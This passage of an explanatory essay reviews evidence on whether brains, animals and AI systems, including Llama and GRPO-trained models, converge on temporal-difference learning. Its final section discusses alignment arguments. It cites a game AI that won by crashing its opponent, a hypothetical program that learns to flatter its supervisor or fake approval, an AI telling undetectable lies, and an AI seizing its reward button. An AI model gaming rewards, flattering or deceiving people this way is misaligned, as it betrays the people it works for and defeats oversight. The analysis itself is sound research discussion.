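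But the network also differed from textbook models. The monkey's learning rate and its tendency to repeat choices both depended on how strong its current preference was. A two-unit network revealed a stranger pattern, in which the value of an unrewarded choice moved toward the value of the other option rather than toward zero.

Suppose the two options have values of 0.3 and 0.8, and the animal picks the lower-valued one and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, Q-learning lowers that option's value from 0.3 to 0.24. If the value instead drifts toward the other option's value at the same rate, it rises to 0.4, even though the reward prediction error is negative. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This suggests that the ordinary model had roughly the right form but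 the wrong update after unrewarded choices.

Rats and mice also departed from the standard models in a two-stage task, where each action usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. Suppose a rat goes left, ends up in the place that going right usually leads to, and finds a reward. Simple Q-learning favours going left again because that action was rewarded, while planning favours going right because that usually leads to the place with the reward. Several animals instead moved toward having no preference, which none of the standard models had predicted. The animals that showed this most strongly also tended to do better at the task.

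Human choices were harder to describe, and the best networks for them had 5 to 20 units, though the tasks were also more complex. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* cites earlier evidence that single past events can have an outsized influence on people's choices, and that the overall range of rewards also matters. A running value for each action does not easily capture either effect.

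The same study includes a nearly direct test of convergence. The team trained a separate network to collect as much reward as possible in a two-stage task, then analysed its choices as it had the animals'. The network's strategy resembled Bayesian inference and differed from that of animals doing the same task. Earlier researchers had interpreted the choices and apparent prediction errors of such networks as signs of model-based reinforcement learning, but other strategies can produce the same patterns.

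In this task, at least, training a network for reward did not lead it to the animals' solution. This is evidence against convergence on a strategy for one task, but weaker evidence against convergence on a general method of learning. The network was trained specifically for the two-stage task, whereas an animal's way of learning has to work in many situations and may well be poorly suited to an artificial task.

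These models also describe only choices, so REINFORCE, which needs no action values, remains a possible explanation for much of this behaviour.

### TD errors in a language model

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Nobody designs it to represent values or TD errors, so finding them there would be surprising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Llama 3 70B using sparse autoencoders, small networks that redescribe a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They checked whether any feature rose and fell with the TD errors of a separate Q-learning program.

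In the first task, Llama made two left-or-right choices in a row and then received points. It often found the best route by trial and error. A Q-learning model described its choices better than a version based only on the next reward. The feature in Llama that best matched the TD error had a correlation of 0.58 with it, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. When the team switched this one feature off, Llama did significantly worse and behaved less like a Q-learner.

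There are several reasons for caution. The team searched all 80 of the model's layers for the best match. They also averaged the program's TD error over the last four transitions, partly because this fit Llama's internal activity well. As a control, they switched off the feature least correlated with the TD error, but that feature may have done very little. A tougher control would switch off equally active features that track something else, such as the number of points. The prompt also told Llama that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent, which is not a neutral instruction for this purpose.

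The second task produced stronger correlations but was even less independent of the theory. Llama read records of Q-learning programs navigating a grid and predicted their next moves. Several features correlated at 0.75 or higher with the programs' TD errors, and switching off four of them made the predictions worse. But tracking a Q-learner's values would help any system predict its moves. The result shows that Llama can model a TD learner, but not that it would use TD learning when it isn't modeling one.

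The third task is more useful because it involved no rewards and no Q-learner. Llama saw a long sequence of words that followed a random path through a hidden network of 15 items, and had to predict the next word. The team compared two ways of learning the network's structure. One counts which item follows which, and the other uses TD learning to estimate how often each item will appear from now on, giving less weight to later appearances. Llama's features matched the TD learner's estimates better than they matched the counts (0.62 against 0.49). They also matched the TD learner's errors much better than they matched a measure of surprise based on the counts (0.60 against 0.18). The best possible accuracy was 25%, and switching off one feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

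Even so, the TD error in this task includes a term that is 1 for the current item and 0 for all others, so a feature that only encodes which item appeared would correlate somewhat with the error. The comparison also had only two candidates. Unlike the agents that learned from 20 steps at a time, Llama can look back over the entire prompt, so it has less need to bootstrap and could estimate the same long-run frequencies in other ways.

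Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's behaviour and the Q-learning model don't match perfectly, that the features they found are specific to each task, and that they don't know which circuits produce the signals. They also studied only one large model in depth. The smaller 8B version of Llama performed at about chance on the first task.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

The search in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* was even more guided. Guowei Xu, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The training rule was itself TD learning. They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least and found that it worked about as well with under 1% of the units in a layer. They named the remaining units value neurons.

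Before the model starts to answer, the signal is fairly weak. The team measured it by the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted value than one it gets wrong, where 50% is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 67%. Question length alone gave 62%, and for one model it outperformed the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting simple signs of difficulty. By the end of an answer, the figure was mostly above 80%.

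For the "dopamine neurons", the team divided each answer into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at the end of each one by having the model finish the answer several times from there. The change in that chance from one paragraph to the next served as the TD error, and a second probe learned to predict it. One unit peaked when the model made a breakthrough and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall match was much weaker, with an average correlation across layers of 0.28 when the team kept only paragraphs with large changes and 0.15 when they included smaller ones.

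Still, when the team used the probe to choose between four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. But the language model's connections don't change while it writes an answer, and the team did not show that the model uses these units to correct its own estimates. The units therefore match dopamine neurons in what they signal, but not in their role in learning.

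The most striking result came from removing value neurons. The team set 1% of the units in a single layer to zero and tested the model on the same maths problems, of which it normally solved 75.2%. They repeated this in four layers.

| Units removed | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random units | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next word | 76.4% | 75.2% |
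| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 65.8% | 48.2% |

These units clearly matter, but not necessarily because they carry value. A model that could no longer estimate how well it was doing might stop too early or pursue bad ideas, but it should still be able to do some of the maths, so a drop to 1.2% looks more like general damage.

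To test whether the damage was specific to reasoning, the team removed value neurons from one layer and asked factual questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one set and fell by 3.0 on another, while maths accuracy fell by about 40 points on two sets. This is some evidence that the damage is specific to reasoning. But general damage could produce a similar gap, because factual answers are short and errors add up over a long solution. Damage that spoiled 7% of steps would ruin only 7% of one-step answers but about half of ten-step solutions.

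The next-word control is also less reassuring than it looks. Language models predict the next word, so removing the units that carry this information should hurt performance badly. Removing the units selected by the next-word probe did no harm. Evidently, a unit can be informative to a probe without the model needing it for that purpose. The value neurons could likewise be informative about value but necessary to the model for some other reason.

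Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activity. In one layer, however, removing several known kinds of unusually large or influential units did much less harm than removing the selected ones. They also say the neuroscience names are analogies and don't establish a biological correspondence.

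The model in the removal experiments had received extra training with rewards for correct answers, which might have created the value neurons, so the team compared it with the original model. About 44% of the top 1% of units were the same in both, against roughly 1% expected by chance. Something that helps to predict success was apparently there before the reward training, although the overlap could also arise because units with unusually large activity persist from one version to the next.

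It makes sense that a text predictor would represent the chance of success, because a solution that is going well continues differently from one that is going badly. That would be a modest form of convergence, since many different algorithms can predict success. It would also make the "dopamine neurons" less surprising, because if a model's activity reflects its chance of success after each paragraph, some of that activity will probably also reflect how the chance has just changed, whether or not the model computes a prediction error.

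Researchers could run a less guided test by fitting tiny recurrent networks to Llama's choices in the points task, as Ji-An and colleagues did with animals. Those networks identified simulated Q-learners even though Q-learning was not specified in advance, so they could show whether Llama learns like a Q-learner, like a monkey, or in some way nobody has yet described.

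## Is there a theoretical reason for brains and machines to arrive at the same solution?

The open searches found value-like predictions in some learners and something else in others. Such searches can only examine one learner's solution at a time, but a theorem could cover all possible solutions. If someone proved that learning from reward has only one good solution, we would expect brains and machines to match, and it would matter much less whether researchers had been looking for the match.

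### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed a theoretical reason to expect convergence, which they called the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They count one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. Many networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, and they can do it in many different ways. Far fewer can sort ordinary photographs into a thousand kinds of object, so a network that can is more likely to resemble a monkey's visual system.

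Part of this is true by definition, since adding a requirement can't increase the number of systems that meet all the requirements. But many systems may still remain, and they may have little in common. A task that rules out 99% of designs could leave two that work in completely different ways.

The classic dopamine task is easy by this standard. TD learning, ANCCR and a learner that waits for the end of the trial can all master it, so the task can't have forced the brain to use TD learning. The problems that shaped the brain's evolution may have been hard enough to force it, but nobody has measured how hard they were.

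### What the theorems prove

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized the principle mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two layered artificial networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below and passes it through a nonlinearity, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if the individual units match one for one, apart from their order and scale. Suppose two units in network A carry the quantities x and y, while two units in network B carry x + y and x − y. The networks are weakly aligned because a linear formula converts either pair into the other, but they are not strongly aligned because no unit in A matches a unit in B.

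The difference shows up once the nonlinearity turns negative numbers into zero. For one input with x = 1 and y = −1 and another with x = 1 and y = −3, A's units output 1 and 0 both times. B's units output 0 and 2 for the first input and 0 and 4 for the second. Because only B still distinguishes the two inputs, no formula can recover B's activity from A's. If the next layer uses that distinction, the networks won't be weakly aligned there.

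Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem reverses this reasoning. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every unit whose nonlinearity matters to the next layer must have a matching unit in the other network. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of such units with which a network of the same design can solve it. In a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% have a match if the task requires at least 80 such units, but only 5% if it requires 5.

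The second theorem offers a possible explanation for the weak alignment. If two networks agree at their final layer, their units also match in every earlier layer. This requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others in its layer. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen connections has zero probability of being one.

Training doesn't choose connections at random, though. Yamins and Nayebi don't rule out that learning could steer networks toward the exceptions, but they see no reason to expect it. Real networks also agree only approximately, and the approximate version of the theorem allows the mismatch to grow with each layer back. If it could double each time, it could be 32 times as large after five layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated how much it grows in any real network.

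We also don't know whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that they are, because spare neurons waste energy. With these reservations, they conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This improves on the informal principle because it is specific enough for researchers to know exactly what they would have to check.

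### Do the theorems apply to learning rules?

The theorems compare trained networks and don't involve how they learned. TD learning is a way of changing a network, and its error matters while the network is still changing. Two networks could end up with identical units even if one learned by TD and the other by waiting for final outcomes.

If anything, contravariance makes the learning rule harder to identify. Suppose a task is so demanding that only one arrangement of units can solve it. Every successful learning rule must then produce that arrangement, so finding it in a brain wouldn't show which rule the brain used.

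The second theorem also assumes that the networks' outputs agree. Two networks that both output accurate values might well have similar internal workings, but that doesn't show that a good learner has to calculate values, and REINFORCE learns without calculating them.

A theorem about representations could still cover an error signal when a network learns a new task through its changing activity while its connections stay fixed, as Llama did in the points game. The error signal is then part of the network's representation. Yamins and Nayebi think their results probably extend to the recurrent networks this requires, but they haven't proved the relevant case, where the hard task is learning itself. In the two-stage task, a network trained this way arrived at a strategy that the animals didn't use.

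Evidence from existing models has the same limit. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Language models that did better on a collection of standard tests had internal activity more like the brain's (a correlation of 0.89 across 36 models). For 594 vision models the correlation was only 0.53, so performance accounted for a bit over a quarter of the variation. The researchers call this convergent evolution. But engineers train such models by backpropagation, which brains may not use, so if the representations are converging, they can apparently do so without a shared learning rule.

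In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few biological facts about neurons, mainly that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes use energy, rule out most of the algorithms a network might otherwise learn. They explicitly set aside how synapses learn. They cite dopamine as an established case where researchers identified the brain's algorithm from the tuning of single neurons, but they don't derive that algorithm from their argument.

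### Different needs, different solutions

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that systems represent the world similarly to the extent that their senses, goals, surroundings and resources overlap. They reject the idea that all capable systems converge on the same representation. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red, and a bigger brain wouldn't give it human vision.

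Bosch and colleagues have a good explanation for why AI models resemble human brains so closely. People chose what to photograph, took the pictures that the models learn from, and named the categories. The models and brains in these comparisons have therefore both learned from a human world, and the studies have hardly sampled anything outside it. The remaining differences are also systematic. For instance, most vision models trained in the usual way rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape.

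This conflicts less with contravariance than it first appears to, because Yamins and Nayebi's theorems concern two solutions to the same task, while Bosch and colleagues mostly argue that different systems have different tasks. The weakness of the Umwelt account is that it can explain almost any amount of similarity after the fact by pointing to a suitable amount of overlap. As a remedy, Bosch and colleagues propose training models with data, designs and goals much further from human ones and seeing where the resemblance breaks down.

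The account is most convincing about the content of valuation, because what counts as a reward and which differences between situations are worth noticing depend on what an animal needs. The TD rule works the same way whether the reward r is nectar, juice or points in a game, so different needs don't by themselves call for different rules. Different resources might, because a learner's memory, its energy supply and how many failures it can tolerate all affect which rule works best for it.

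### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells in the brain's navigation system show how much such details can matter. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular pattern of triangles. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but the patterns are shifted relative to each other. There is good evidence that grid cells help animals with path integration, which means keeping track of their position from their own movements.

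Several teams trained recurrent networks on path integration and reported that grid cells emerged. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in networks whose units couldn't have negative activity (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*). These results looked like especially good evidence of convergence, because nobody seemed to have designed the networks to produce grids.

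Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in 2022 in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, after training more than 11,000 networks. Most could locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, the threshold for success, as they moved through a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Few had grid cells, even though one grid-like unit was enough for a network to qualify and the team had concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

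The difference lay in the format in which the programmers trained the network to output its position. Plain coordinates didn't produce grids, and neither did target units that each respond to one place with a simple bump of activity. Grids appeared when each bump was surrounded by a ring of inhibition with a particular mathematical form. In one sweep of 1,086 runs using a closely related form, only one run clearly produced grids, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting points failed. The bump width the programmers chose also set the grid spacing, and the networks formed only one grid module, whereas animals have several.

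Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already accounted for these results. They argued that the ringed targets worked reliably and that simple bumps could work too with the right settings, and they released code to show it. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that the new code used a more elaborate network and produced square grids. The grids disappeared when the team reduced dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, although the network still tracked its position well. They also pointed out that the reply had tested the ringed targets only at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, grids appeared at some widths but not others. Most tellingly, they noted that networks with no information about movement can also form grids when trained on the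 ringed targets, so path integration can't be what produces the grids in those networks.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, are more hopeful. They don't think that careful tuning is fatal, because the brain could simply use the settings that work. They see the ringed targets as a more serious problem, since real place cells, which fire at particular locations, don't have such rings. But they also find that theories need path integration to explain why the hexagonal patterns in an animal's modules line up. Theories without it can produce hexagonal patterns, but the patterns point in different directions.

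Dorrell and Whittington then calculated which code for position is best under various conditions, assuming that cells' activity can't be negative. Here, a "simple" readout adds up the cells' activity with fixed weights, while a "flexible" one can also respond to particular combinations of cells.

| Number of neurons | Readout | Path integration required? | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Either | Either | Place cells |
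| Scarce | Simple | No | Place cells |
| Scarce | Simple | Yes | One module of grid cells |
| Scarce | Flexible | No | Cells that each fire at several scattered places |
| Scarce | Flexible | Yes | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last row describes the grid system that animals have. So there is a good theoretical reason for grid cells, but it depends on the combination of the task, a shortage of neurons, and how the rest of the brain reads those neurons. Researchers took more than a decade to find this combination, and they knew throughout that it had to produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that trained networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already seen them in rats.

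Even a matching pattern may hide a different mechanism. In the brain, cells tuned to both position and direction seem to push the activity from one grid cell to the next. Standard trained networks instead split the problem into one-dimensional parts, which they handle with cells that fire in bands, and they can track position without using their grid cells at all. Dorrell and Whittington call this an open puzzle. (In their other paper of the same year, they cite path integration as a case where trained networks do find the brain's precise mechanism.)

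### What is TD learning best at?

The grid cell research shows why we should ask which conditions would make a solution the best one. The natural alternative to TD learning is to wait for the final outcome before updating value estimates, which computer scientists call a Monte Carlo method.

| | Waiting for the outcome | TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Each prediction moves toward | The total reward that actually followed | The next reward plus the next prediction |
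| Bias | None | Present while the next prediction is wrong |
| Variance | Includes every chance event up to the end | Includes one step of chance events |
| Memory needed | Every situation since the start | The previous situation |

Suppose a journey has ten steps, and the reward on each varies independently, with a variance of 1. The total reward has a variance of 10, while the TD target has a variance of 1 plus any error in the next prediction. TD learning therefore gets a steadier signal, but that signal is biased until the later predictions are good.

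In an example similar to one Sutton and Barto use, a learner has been in situation B 20 times and found a reward on 15 of them. On one of the unrewarded occasions, it came from situation A, which it had never visited before. Someone who looks only at what followed A would estimate its value as 0. TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same experience, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B was rewarded three times in four.

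The answer of 0.75 is better if what happens at B doesn't depend on how you got there. If passing through A scares off the food, 0 is closer to the truth, but a TD learner that treats every visit to B alike will never learn this, however often it passes through A. TD learning's advantage therefore depends on how states are represented, and the need to make assumptions about that representation also makes the theory hard to test in animals.

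Sutton and Barto show that, when the assumption holds, TD learning on a fixed set of experiences arrives at the values you would get by building the most likely model of the world and solving it exactly. It does this without the memory or computation that such a model would need. That is probably the best argument for TD learning as a natural solution, but it doesn't make TD learning the best method for every learner. A learner with plenty of computing power could build the model, and one with plenty of experience could wait for outcomes. Nobody has proved that TD learning is generally faster than waiting. In practice it usually is when outcomes are noisy, though mixtures of the two often do better than either.

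### Language models trained without a value function

Language models offer a current test, because engineers train them with rewards and can use any method that works. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict value. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 the following year, and GRPO and similar methods then spread widely.

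GRPO has the model answer the same question many times and compares the scores. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training rescales these differences and uses them to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same credit. GRPO is descended from REINFORCE and never uses one prediction to correct another.

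The average of 0.25 is still an estimate of value, since it estimates the reward the model can expect on the question, but it is calculated only once the outcomes are known. There is no longer a learned value function or a TD error.

This works because a computer can easily store a whole answer and return the model to the same question many times, and averaging over many attempts reduces the variance. A mouse can't repeat the same experience exactly. PPO's value network can also be as large as the language model itself, so training without one saves computation.

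Some of the value network's poor reputation may come from how people trained it. Researchers reported in 2024 that the value networks in PPO were barely better than chance at picking the most promising of several next steps in a maths solution. In 2025 a team at ByteDance changed how it trained the value network, and its method then beat leading methods that don't use a value network on a difficult maths competition. So engineers haven't settled on a single solution even for language models.

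Some of the most capable learners people have built improved through reward without TD errors, which is strong evidence against the idea that learning from reward has one best solution for all circumstances. The evidence is still compatible with a narrower claim, that a learner with little memory and no chance to retry benefits from correcting its predictions as it goes. Animals fit that description, and so did the machine-discovered rule that had to learn from 20 steps at a time.

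### Prediction errors in insects

Evolution could provide learning systems that developed independently, which engineering can't because researchers read each other's papers. Monkeys, mice, rats and songbirds count as only one case, because they inherited their dopamine systems from a common vertebrate ancestor. Insects are more promising as an independent case, since their line separated from ours well over 500 million years ago.

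In 1993 Martin Hammer described a single neuron in the honeybee that responds to sugar. Activating it just after an odour taught the bee to respond to that odour, as if sugar had followed. After training, the neuron responded to the learned odour, and its response to the expected sugar shrank. This looks a lot like the pattern in Schultz's monkeys. In 1995, a year before their paper on dopamine, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and others used the bee neuron in a prediction-error model.

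Fruit flies have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. Johannes Felsenberg and colleagues found in 2018 that when an odour is no longer followed by the electric shock a fly expects, the fly needs certain reward neurons to learn that the odour is now safe. The missing punishment acts as a reward, as it must if the fly learns from prediction errors. The fly seems to use two sets of cells to send the signals that a mammal can send with bursts and dips in the activity of one set.

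Most of this evidence concerns errors at the moment of the outcome, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts. In 2023, Daichi Yamada and colleagues found something closer to TD learning. They traced a circuit in flies through which an odour that already predicts reward triggers dopamine release, which then teaches the fly about a second odour. This is second-order conditioning, which helped to motivate TD learning. In behavioural tests, crickets show blocking, but results in bees and flies have been mixed or negative.

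It is unclear whether insects and vertebrates evolved prediction errors separately. Their last common ancestor almost certainly had dopamine, and some biologists argue that parts of the insect brain descend from the same ancestral structure as the vertebrate basal ganglia, which include the striatum. But these biologists usually compare the basal ganglia with the insect's central complex, while the fly's dopamine neurons for learning about odours connect to a different structure, the mushroom body. The bee's neuron releases octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, instead of dopamine, though in flies octopamine works partly through dopamine neurons.

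The differences in wiring suggest that at least some of the machinery evolved separately, perhaps from inherited parts. The common ancestor could have had only a simple dopamine signal for "good" or "bad", and each lineage could have later evolved a way to subtract the expectation from it. The ancestor could equally have done the subtraction already, and the wiring could have diverged afterward. On present evidence, the prediction error evolved at most twice in animals, and possibly only once.

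## How much weight can arguments about AI alignment place on these matches?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some are interested in dopamine because humans are the only generally intelligent learners anyone knows of, and many humans turn out fairly kind. If brains and machines learn from reward in the same way, perhaps machines can turn out kind too. Other researchers find the same resemblance alarming.

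Neither conclusion follows from the match alone. Even if prediction errors drive learning in both the brain and some machine, we still wouldn't know how much else the two have in common.

### Learning rule, rewards, experience and values

A learning rule such as TD learning turns rewards into changes in the learner. A reward function sets how much reward each event brings, which is the r in the formula. Experience determines which events the learner meets. The result is a set of values in the everyday sense, the things the learner cares about and acts on. These are different from V, which is only a prediction of reward, but they are easy to confuse because both are called "value".

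*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using brain research to make AI safer, makes similar distinctions. It treats a system's objective, architecture and learning rule as separate parts, and adds the environment the system learns in.

Imagine a program that can either do careful work or flatter its supervisor. The supervisor's habits are part of its experience.

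| Learning rule | What earns a reward | How often the supervisor smiles at careful work / at flattery | What the program comes to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | A smile | 90% / 20% | Careful work |
| Prediction errors | A smile | 60% / 80% | Flattery |
| Prediction errors | Work that passes an independent check | 60% / 80% | Careful work |
| REINFORCE, without predictions | A smile | 60% / 80% | Flattery |

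Three of these programs share a learning rule, but only one of them learns to flatter. The program with a different rule also learns to flatter, because it had the same rewards and supervisor as that one. Its behaviour doesn't reveal whether its goal is to flatter, to get smiles or to make the supervisor happy. Those goals would lead to different behaviour only in a new situation, for example if the program found a way to fake the smile.

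Mice, monkeys and songbirds all have dopamine neurons that signal some kind of error, but they want very different things. A person with no empathy presumably learns with the same kind of dopamine neurons as everyone else. So systems that share a learning rule can still have very different values.

### Byrnes's warning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, makes the most detailed alignment argument based on this division between learning and reward. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (revised 2026) assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the striatum, to a Learning Subsystem that starts with almost no built-in knowledge. The rest is a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate and supply the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this a remarkable synthesis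 of the research.

Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, argues that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, will tend to be ruthless if it chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning. Such algorithms find whatever scores well, whether or not the programmer intended it. He cites a program that learned to win five-in-a-row on an infinite board by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. This was harmless in a game, but a far more capable system that treated the real world the same way would be dangerous.

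An obvious objection is that most people aren't ruthless all the time, even though Byrnes holds that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning. He answers that humans have an unusual reward function, with innate drives that make other people's feelings matter to us. Those drives evolved as reward functions were tried out over an immense number of lives. By a rough estimate he cites, this took about a quadrillion times the computation needed to train GPT-5. AI programmers don't have enough computation for a search like that, so they write the reward function themselves, and he thinks nobody knows how to write one that produces kindness.

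Competition might favor cooperative AIs, because groups of them could outcompete groups whose members keep betraying each other, much as cooperation may have helped early humans. Byrnes replies that competition can only select among AIs that somebody has built. He also expects ruthless AIs to cooperate well enough by other means, such as contracts or making copies of themselves.

The warning depends little on neuroscience. Its evidence that such algorithms are ruthless comes from decades of experience with AI programs, and he discusses the brain mainly because it seems to be an exception that he has to explain. If dopamine turned out to mark the causes of important events, or to set the speed of learning, the warning would be no stronger or weaker. If the brain turned out not to use reinforcement learning at all, the warning might be a little stronger, because humans would no longer be an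 exception.

The explanation of the exception is weaker than the warning. Byrnes reconciles his rule with its one conspicuous counterexample by adding an unusual reward function. Defenders of TD learning did something similar when they changed the state representation to accommodate recordings that didn't fit the theory. Byrnes's explanation could well be right, but it needs independent evidence. People might instead acquire most of their morality through language and culture, with innate drives supplying only the raw material, or they might behave decently because they live among equals who can punish them.

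### Could human drives make an AI kind?

Byrnes also draws hope from the same account, because if a reward function makes people kind, programmers might learn from it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers a future AI that runs the brain's algorithm and whose code lets programmers insert any reward function they choose. He calls that choice by far the most important place to intervene.

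He has two human drives in mind. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. The other, Approval Reward, makes it rewarding to think that a friend approves of you, and he believes it leads to pride, honesty and respect for norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

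This goes well beyond the dopamine findings. Someone has to work out the drives, write them as code, and hope that they shape a machine as they shape a child. Byrnes warns that the last step may fail, because human drives normally operate in a human body and culture, and at human speed. An AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would make them feel good. An AI with the wrong sense of who deserves sympathy might ignore people, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

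Byrnes presents one of his worries as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being exposed and ashamed, but a vastly more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would detect. The optimist answers that people also take pride in how they would look to someone who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. The pessimist points out that people with unchecked power tend to behave badly. The optimist hopes programmers could find whatever makes people need that social check and adjust it.

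Recordings of dopamine neurons will not settle this exchange, because it is about what happens when the rewards stay the same but the experience changes to one of having immense power.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as together they produce safe behaviour in the situations where the AI gets a chance to do harm. If so, safety doesn't require a match with the brain, so a mismatch isn't a reason for alarm.

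### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different account of where human values come from. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. In this account, a person's values are a collection of such shards.

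On this view, genes supply only crude rewards, and experience builds the rest. Pope and Turner reject the idea that human values are an enormously complicated set of innate drives. That is encouraging for alignment, because nobody would have to write human values out in full. *Shard Theory*, a post that tests the theory against human learning, suggests that the same might apply to AI systems, since they often learn by reinforcement too. AXRP (2023), an interview series on AI safety, introduces Pope's approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

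Shard theory depends more on how the brain works than Byrnes's warning does. Its defenders accept that it would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning. The theory needs a process that strengthens whatever led to a reward, but several algorithms do that, so it doesn't depend on TD errors. The smile example, which works backward from a reward, is closer to ANCCR than to TD learning. Jeong's results would therefore not undermine shard theory.

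Critics have focused on the account of human values. Some object that it includes too little about how genes influence what people care about. Others think that people get most of their abstract values from language and the demands of living in large groups, and that reward contributes little directly. If so, the shared learning rule explains only a small part of why people have humane values, and it's a poor reason to expect a machine to have them.

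The theory also allows almost any values, given a suitable history of rewards. Its defenders say it should, since people have a wide range of values. That is reasonable, but it means we can infer hardly anything about which values an AI will have from the claim that AI learns like people. Another post, *Shard Theory*, gives an overview of the research programme and describes its aim as explaining how a learner's schedule of rewards relates to the values it learns. Alignment researchers would need to know that relation, but the match is evidence only that the same relation might hold in both cases.

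Byrnes makes a similar complaint. He accepts that a trained AI may want a complicated mix of things, but he finds this reassuring only if the mix includes real concern for people. An AI that wanted many kinds of office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. He also thinks the two sides talk past each other, because much discussion of shard theory concerns learners that don't plan, whereas he expects AGI to plan.

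### Will a learner come to want reward itself?

Turner made a separate argument in 2022 that applies directly to machines. He argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, which are usually about something other than reward. Many people had assumed instead that a sufficiently intelligent AI trained with rewards would try to get reward for its own sake, perhaps by seizing control of whatever delivers it.

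He imagines a robot that someone rewards, by pressing a button, whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever helps it notice, pick up and dispose of rubbish. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and make the robot stop cleaning up, so a robot that cares about tidiness would leave the button alone. People do much the same when they avoid a drug they know would be intensely rewarding.

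Textbook proofs that a learner will end up maximizing its reward don't contradict this, because they assume the learner tries every action often enough. No person tries every drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

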